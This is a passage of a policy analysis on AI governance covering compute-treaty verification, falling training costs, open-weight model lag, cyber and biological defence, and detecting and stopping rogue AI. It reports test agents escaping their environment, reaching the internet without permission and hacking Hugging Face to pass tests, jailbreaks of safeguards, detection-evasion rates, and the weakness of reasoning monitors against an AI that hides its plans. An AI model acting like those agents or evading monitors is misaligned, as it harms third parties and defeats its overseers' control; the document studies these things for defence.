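A state can rely on verification without certainty. In the worked example of the American and Chinese choices, a state that saw a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe should hold back if it was at least 69 per cent sure that its rival was doing so too. Suppose the state starts out 50 per cent confident that its rival is complying, and inspectors then search and find nothing. If the inspectors had probability d of finding a secret project if one existed, the state's confidence rises to 1/(2 − d). To reach 69 per cent, d has to be about 56 per cent.

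The standard rises quickly when a state is less frightened or more suspicious:

| Risk of catastrophe | Initial belief that the rival complies | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | None |
| 10% | 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 20% | 89% |
| 7% | 50% | 92% |

These figures come from invented payoffs, but the higher ones are close to the standard used for nuclear material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the IAEA's modelling standard as about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion. Nobody has tested a comparable system for AI, so saying that present methods reach 56 or 90 per cent would be a guess.

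The inspectors also have to find the project in time. If they had a 10 per cent chance of exposing it each month, they would catch a three-week training run only about 7 per cent of the time. Over two years, the chance would rise to 92 per cent. A secret attempt at superintelligence would probably require years of experiments and repeated training, which would give inspectors many more chances to detect it. But a new method, or AI systems that speed up research, could shorten those years to months.

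With full access to factories and data centres, governments might already be able to detect a long project that used tens of thousands of chips. They could not reliably find 64 chips in a warehouse or a few researchers with eight chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines workable ways to check some agreements, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. This is a reason for hope about detecting the larger projects.

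Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because physical access can often replace devices that do not exist yet. Verification therefore depends on political will as well as technology. Governments could narrow the technical gap by paying for trial inspections and inviting experts to try to defeat the equipment. But Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals concentrate on monitored facilities and pay less attention to hidden ones, where they expect enforcement to fail first. Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to enforce any fixed limit indefinitely, because better chips and methods keep making violations easier. They think societies will eventually need defences as well.

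## How quickly dangerous capabilities become cheap and spread

How long a limit on AI stays useful and how long defenders have to prepare both depend on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A compute limit might keep a capability out of reach for four years at the slowest of these rates, but only one year at the fastest.

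### Why the cost falls

New model designs, better training data, and better ways of training a model after its first and largest run all reduce the computing a developer needs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of this reduction may come from better data, which would make the usual name, "algorithmic progress", misleading. If so, a research ban would also be harder to enforce, because a company that cleans and selects text for an ordinary product looks even less like a forbidden laboratory than a company that designs new models does.

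Better chips make each operation cheaper but don't reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. A treaty limit counted in FLOP therefore doesn't weaken when Nvidia sells a faster chip, although the chip allows a secret site to be smaller. If training a given model takes a third as much computing each year as the year before, and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt (the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite), the electricity needed falls nearly fivefold a year.

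Developers can also copy stronger models through distillation, which means training a new model on a better one's answers. This saves them much of the work of discovering how to produce such answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many people think Chinese companies have made large gains by distilling American models, though several of the companies deny it. Distillation may work better for some abilities than for others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the Chinese model's weakness at hacking to suspected distillation.

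### Estimates of the speed

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from an established formula for a language model's error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues let the "effective" values of N and D grow exponentially over time, so that a model from 2022 behaves as if it were larger, and had been trained on more text, than an otherwise identical one from 2020. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If each were about 1.7-fold a year, developers would need about a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance, which is close to what the study found for 2012 to 2023.

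Other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and a study by Gundlach and colleagues that found about threefold for open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough check. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on Epoch's index of general capability. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ and scores 133. It scored higher with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at least 2.8-fold a year.

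More recent studies find faster progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows the main run. For each level of test score, a MIRI researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The median slope gives 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by the researcher's judgement gives about 60-fold.

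The researcher expects about 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 200, a range wide enough to include all the other estimates. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a test score was reasonable or slightly high. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests. Many of these models also reason at length before answering, which makes them more expensive to run and offsets some of the saving in training. Epoch AI warns that changing the statistical assumptions can alter some estimates almost tenfold.

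### How long a compute limit would last

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 100 times the ceiling of 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches the ceiling after ln 100 / ln g years. The last column of the table shows when a single H100 chip, running at half speed as in the earlier examples, could complete the training in a year, ignoring the limits of the chip's memory.

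| Yearly fall in compute needed | Requirement halves every | Within the limit after | Within reach of one H100 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

Which row applies depends on whether anyone has already built a system with the capability. The MIRI rates measure how fast other developers catch up with a level someone has reached, which they can do partly by copying. If a worldwide halt began before anyone had reached the level, developers would have no stronger model to copy, and the lower rates would be a better guide. The higher rates could apply if the capability already existed, especially if the system's outputs or weights had spread.

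All these rates also come from years in which researchers could publish freely and experiment on ever cheaper chips. A ban on research would slow progress, but nobody knows by how much. If it halved the rate (on a logarithmic scale), all the times in the table would double. If it cut the rate to a tenth, the capability would come within the limit after 42 years at the slowest rate and 11 at the fastest. If Scher's speculative guess about the effect of a ban is right, the limit would last at least that long.

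The compute limit would itself slow research somewhat. In the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one participant argues that most clever new methods would never have appeared without cheaper computing, because researchers find them by trial and error and later give a tidier account of how they found them. Another commenter accepts that higher prices discourage experiments but expects hardware limits to fail eventually. Scher's evidence that many important methods needed only a few chips supports the second view.

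### How far behind open-weight models are

Most people who want a dangerous capability will wait for somebody to publish a model that has it and will never train one themselves. For misuse, the delay before an open-weight model catches up with the leading models therefore matters more than the cost of training.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to late 2025. To measure the lag, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was six months under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

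The delay for hacking is similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, then almost seven months old. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results show how the models compare but don't establish what they could do to a well-guarded company.

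The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model four months behind on hacking and about six months behind overall. But CAISI's results suggest that popular tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 42 and 78. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. Companies also keep some of their best models private, so a capability may exist for months before the public release from which the gap is measured.

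Later figures show no clear trend:

- In October 2026, Epoch found Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).
- On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on general ability. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.
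- In late November, Tom's Hardware estimated that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because the United States had restricted chip rentals abroad and American companies had made distillation harder.

If the nine-month forecast proves right, it will be good evidence that governments and companies can slow the spread of a capability without a treaty, but only by a few months.

Models that people can run at home catch up only a little later than large open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. Large models are already cheap to use, with AISI's simulated attack costing about $85 a run with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

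### Why the same numbers trouble both sides

Faster progress would make a ban fail sooner, which seems to favour defence, but it also gives defenders less time. Suppose a closed model becomes able to carry out a new kind of attack in January. If present lags hold, an open-weight model could match it between May and August, and a model that runs on a home computer could do so by the following January. That is enough time for a software company to fix many flaws, but not for a water company that needs three years to replace its control equipment.

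In one case, defenders had a head start of only months before a dangerous AI capability spread. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex attacks on software by itself. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important programs. About five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build such attacks too, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. The paper is by employees of Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 may be worse at building these attacks than Mythos Preview.

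Once a city has installed good air filters, they keep working as AI gets cheaper, whereas a compute limit needs constant tightening to hold back the same capability. But defenders face new dangers for as long as frontier AI advances. A limit that worked for only 1.1 years would still give them about twice as much time as the current lag, provided they already knew what to prepare for.

### Would a lasting restriction require mass surveillance?

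Governments could respond to falling costs by lowering their limits. Inspectors would then have to track small groups of chips, and eventually single chips, as well as large data centres. Secret sites would also be smaller and harder to find. This is why Toner expects permanent nonproliferation to become ever more invasive. She points out that export controls are useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement, though they can limit how many organisations build the largest clusters.

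Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the new powers would be permanent. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments did not have to rebuild nuclear controls every few years, whereas each new digital technology with dangerous uses could bring demands for more control. As an example of the public accepting such powers, they say that the terrorist attacks that followed the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance.

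In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for accepting much more surveillance. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Out of billions of people, a few would do it, and police who act only after a crime would be too late.

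Bostrom hypothesises that such a technology will eventually appear if development continues, and that it will almost certainly cause devastation unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary widely. One remedy he describes is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it finds something suspicious. He recognises the danger of tyranny, and he claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

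Bryan Caplan, an economist, had already given a strong reason to resist this remedy in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that changes of leader and the example of freer countries had weakened past totalitarian states, and that a world government with modern technology might escape both. The resulting permanent tyranny could be a catastrophe comparable to the one it was meant to prevent. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) argues that a complex, closely connected civilisation may collapse through a combination of ordinary failures, without any black ball. Backup systems and spare capacity would help against this, but watching individuals would do little.

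The easy-nukes example also leaves out most of what makes real attacks difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, use special equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. At each step, governments can control something narrower than everyone's computer. Bostrom's argument would regain its force if AI removed all these obstacles, or if a small group could release a rogue superintelligence, since a computer might be the only equipment they needed.

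Supporters of a ban hope to avoid ever wider surveillance by halting frontier AI development. This would work only if research stopped too. Governments would then mainly have to watch thousands of specialists and large stocks of chips, which is intrusive but far from monitoring everyone. If methods kept improving, governments would have to watch many more people or let the limit lapse.

The objection is much weaker against a delay of a year or two, which Toner herself supports for the release of dangerous capabilities. Governments could also promise in advance never to monitor ordinary home computers. That would protect most people's privacy, but the restriction would stop working once the dangerous capability could run on a home computer.

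## Whether defenders can keep up with people who misuse AI

Once criminals or terrorists can run a dangerous model on their own computers, controls on AI no longer stop them, and safety depends on how well their targets have prepared. Most of the evidence on whether defenders can keep up comes from computer security and biology. In computer security, defenders can use the same AI as attackers and send out a software fix within minutes. In biology, defenders have to make and distribute physical goods, but attackers need laboratory skills that a model may not give them.

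### Why extra effort can help attackers first

The offence-defence balance can shift as both sides put more effort into a conflict, even if the technology stays the same. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models to study this shift in ground invasions and in cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra investment favoured attackers when investment was low and defenders when it was high. AI may produce the same pattern where it lets both sides do much more of what they already do.

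A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 20 unknown flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each has probability q of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is q(1 − q), so the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − [1 − q(1 − q)]²⁰. The last column of the table shows what happens if the defender repairs only nine in ten of the flaws it finds.

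| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds if the defender repairs everything it finds | Attacker succeeds if the defender repairs 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 88% |

When both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because each side keeps finding flaws that the other has missed. Later, both sides find nearly all the flaws, and the defender has already fixed the ones the attacker could use. But the defender gains very little from this later stage if it leaves one in ten of the flaws it finds unfixed.

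In practice, attackers' and defenders' searches for software flaws are not independent. If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. But programmers keep adding new code, and with it new flaws.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology usually shifts the balance much. Part of his evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict, which has no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths do not measure the balance. The First World War supports this objection, since trenches and machine guns made defence very strong and millions of people still died. We can therefore learn little about AI from the historical death rate, and evidence from particular fields is more useful.

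### How well AI can attack a network

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. The April results below are from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results are from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Report in 2026 | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
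|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

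AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in, typically taking about 15 hours at a cost of $168.

These tests measured capability under favourable conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and that no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security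 team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

Other tests also suggest that detection is still useful. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 per cent of tasks that involved evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 51 per cent of the evasion tasks. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. If evasion is improving more slowly than attack, organisations have good reason to spend more on people and software that watch for intruders.

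Attackers already use AI in real attacks, though so far mostly against old weaknesses. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). It said the tools gave attackers no new abilities but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In late November an attack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take several services offline, but it kept paying pensions and benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government has not named the tools or published forensic findings.

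### What Project Glasswing found and what developers repaired

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of defenders through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations that maintain widely used software took part at first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

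Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The paper also describes how Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 possible flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 repairs, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs. The share repaired had doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still awaiting repair had tripled to about 4,460. Another 30,000 or so possible flaws had not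 been reported to maintainers.

Repairs are delayed because people have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a fix that does not break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

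The published figures also have weaknesses. More than 3,000 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws that both it and a maintainer had assessed as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severely. Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 repairs while its detailed record listed 202.

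In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check its claims, and denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. AISI's May results give some independent support for Anthropic's view of Mythos, though ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Project Glasswing has helped some large companies, but it has done much less for the volunteers whose code those companies use.

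### How much a head start is worth

A repair protects a vulnerable system only once the owner installs it. Suppose, for illustration, that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days. After t days, the share still exposed is (1/2)^(t/60). A four-month head start would then leave 25 per cent exposed, and a 12-month head start would leave less than 2 per cent. The table, which counts a month as 30 days, also includes a faster and a slower rate.

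| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Exposed after 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 60 days | 25% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 180 days | 63% | 50% | 25% |

Installing fixes twice as fast helps defenders as much as doubling their head start over attackers. It may also be easier, since AISI finds that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the most advanced models at hacking. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

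The example is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes a fix exists on the first day. If developers take two months to write one, a four-month head start leaves half the systems exposed. Second, it assumes owners can eventually repair every system. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 28 per cent of public-sector computing in 2024 was "risky legacy" technology, which is outdated and hard to update. If a tenth of the systems in the example could never receive the fix, about 11 per cent would still be exposed after a year.

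Software companies also have to decide when to publish the details of a flaw. By convention they wait about 45 days after a fix becomes available. At the 60-day rate, nearly 60 per cent of systems would still be vulnerable when the details were published. A longer wait would protect users who are slow to install the fix, but it would leave other defenders less informed.

Safeguards in private models can delay some attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts, so real attackers can't simply keep trying, but they can switch to an open-weight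 model once one is good enough.

### What the biology trial found

AISI says that leading AI models far outperform specialists on its biology questions, on which the specialists scored 38 per cent. It also says that knowledge alone does not make a model as helpful in the laboratory as an experienced researcher, though models have become better at planning and troubleshooting experiments.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet, then measured how many could complete a series of laboratory tasks. In the AI group 5.2 per cent succeeded, against 6.6 per cent in the internet group, which is four people against five in groups of about equal size.

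The researchers registered their plan in advance and independent judges assessed the results, so the trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Before the trial, people had to guess this from written tests.

The trial can't rule out a smaller but still dangerous effect. There were only nine successes, so the rough 95 per cent range runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. A terrorist group might also recruit a trained biologist, who would need less help with practical work and might benefit more from a model's advice. By the end of 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. Governments that want to know whether the adaptation buffer for novices still exists would need to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, and with more participants.

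### Biological defences that do not depend on AI

Defenders do not have to wait for such trials, because DNA screening, disease monitoring, protective equipment and vaccines work whether or not an attacker used AI. These measures act at different times.

Screening can stop an attack before anyone falls ill. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks the customer's identity before shipping anything. It can screen while processing the order, so coverage is a bigger problem than speed. A company that screens carefully bears costs that a careless competitor avoids. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage within one country, but suppliers abroad would need to follow similar rules.

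Monitoring shortens the time between the first infections and the response. If the number of cases doubles every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days earlier means facing an eighth as many cases. Regular testing of sewage and hospital samples can give early warning, as long as laboratories look for unfamiliar organisms as well as the usual ones and somebody has the authority to act on a worrying result.

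Masks and clean air can help from the first day of an outbreak, because they work against many airborne diseases and nobody has to identify the organism first. They also do not have to be perfect. If each patient would normally infect R other people, an outbreak shrinks once protective measures prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections. That is 67 per cent for a disease with R = 3, and 93 per cent for one with R = 15, as in Buterin's example. In this respect biological defence can be easier than computer security, where one remaining flaw may be enough to let an attacker in. But masks have to be stockpiled nearby before the outbreak, and improving ventilation in buildings takes years.

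Vaccines give more lasting protection but arrive later. In 2020 almost 11 months passed between the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome and Britain's approval of the first fully tested vaccine against it. The G7 countries have since supported a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Even that would be too slow by itself for a fast outbreak, because cases that doubled every five days would multiply about a millionfold in 100 days if nothing slowed them. Defenders would need masks, clean air and early warning to hold back the disease until a vaccine was ready.

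### Where attackers keep the advantage, and what would reduce it

Defence against AI-assisted hacking looks most feasible for large software and cloud companies. They can use the best models to find flaws in their own code, fix them without asking anyone, and install many updates automatically. They can also afford to monitor their networks around the clock. Defence against a contagious disease also looks feasible if governments have stockpiled equipment and the disease does not spread too easily.

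Attackers keep the advantage against hospitals, councils and small companies with old equipment and few security staff. AI makes this worse because an attacker can now try thousands of such targets cheaply. These organisations can still limit the damage by disconnecting equipment they cannot repair, keeping tested backups and practising how to work without their computers. In biology, attackers have the advantage where harm comes before any warning. Masks and vaccines can stop an epidemic but do little for the first people infected.

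Some of the remedies are fairly cheap. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to repair. If each of Project Glasswing's roughly 4,460 reports of unrepaired flaws took one engineer that long, the work would keep about 190 engineers busy for a year. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost about $40 million. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the project at $100 million or more, which is over twice as much. Governments and large software users could pay for a permanent team to check reports and help volunteers write fixes.

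Installing the fixes would cost far more, because it means replacing old equipment and hiring staff in thousands of places. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced AI tools for defence, but Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June. Small organisations could share security teams, as schools in one district share other services. Regulators can push larger ones. In a joint statement published by the FCA, the British financial authorities advise firms to consider automated defences that can match the speed of AI attacks, and say they expect firms to recover quickly from disruption.

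Biological defence needs public money even more, since no company earns much from masks that stay in a warehouse or a vaccine factory that stands idle. Governments would have to sign long-term contracts for both, and keep paying for sewage testing in years without an outbreak. They would also need to decide in advance who can release the stockpiles and order emergency production. If they wait until an attack, they could lose the time gained by detecting it early.

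## Whether a rogue AI could be found and stopped

Good computer security would obstruct both human hackers and a rogue AI. But police cannot arrest a rogue AI, and it may keep running on other computers after its developer shuts it down. To stop one, people would have to notice the problem, work out which AI system was responsible, contain it, and recover from the damage without letting it start again. A mistake at one step can ruin the next. For example, a government that blames a foreign rival for a rogue AI's actions may attack a country whose help it needs.

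### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly people noticed and identified a real case. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, with some safeguards turned off. Agents running on these models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for material to help them complete the tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the 16 July entry, which comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

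| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team saw signs of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; staff traced it to the tests but advised that they could continue |
| 5 July | After the agents had made an internal service fail, OpenAI took it offline and cut off their access |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
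| 8 July | Agents got onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by AI agents earlier that week |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected this activity with the attack |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in within five days of its start. OpenAI, the developer, took eight days. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since OpenAI staff first saw agents using the internet without permission.

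OpenAI's tools had raised alarms, but people misjudged them, a problem that more sensors would not have solved. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, and says its incident leaders did not realise in early July how much the agents were communicating with one another.

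OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used. During its own investigation, OpenAI found some Hugging Face passwords and keys and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

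AI helped the defenders. Hugging Face first detected the break-in through a language model it uses to sort real alarms from false ones. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, which is a drawback of relying on a few closely guarded models. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and it advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need one.

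A determined rogue AI would be harder to catch than these agents. By OpenAI's account, they were trying to pass tests, not to survive or take power, and they ran on the company's own computers, where staff could switch them off. Outsiders have little independent evidence about the missed warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore leaves out the June decision to let the tests continue.

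### Why governments need to know who is responsible

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran on a much worse attack. About 50 people, a third of them current or former US officials, played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched it and have spread through computer systems around the world.

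The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

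The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of power and water systems. They also found that they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them. Much of that would depend on private companies, some of them foreign.

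An exercise cannot show what a government would actually do, and the players in this one were told after a week what was responsible. In July 2026 the developer identified the source because it recognised its own agents. If an unknown group had been running a modified open-weight model, perhaps nobody would have come forward. Laws that make companies report serious incidents would help with the easier cases, as would the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

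### Systems for switching agents off

Both companies changed their procedures after the attack. Hugging Face, whose systems the agents had moved through over a weekend, now alerts a staff member within minutes of a serious warning on any day of the week. OpenAI has added an AI monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when the monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

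OpenAI says its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and it wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic. Automatic shutdown would be a bigger change than the monitor itself, because in June staff had an alarm and let the tests continue. The monitor's weakness is that it depends on what the model writes, so an AI that concealed its plans could leave nothing suspicious to read.

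MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and it blocks the passwords and keys that the agent needs. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of agents that work through a customer's accounts, but the product could not stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

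In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, suggested AI chips that run only while they hold a valid licence. Authorities could then stop a rogue AI by refusing to renew the licences of the chips it was using. Engineers would have to make the mechanism much harder to defeat than present versions, and chips without it would keep working. The countries that make and use advanced chips would also have to cooperate, so this defence itself needs an international agreement.

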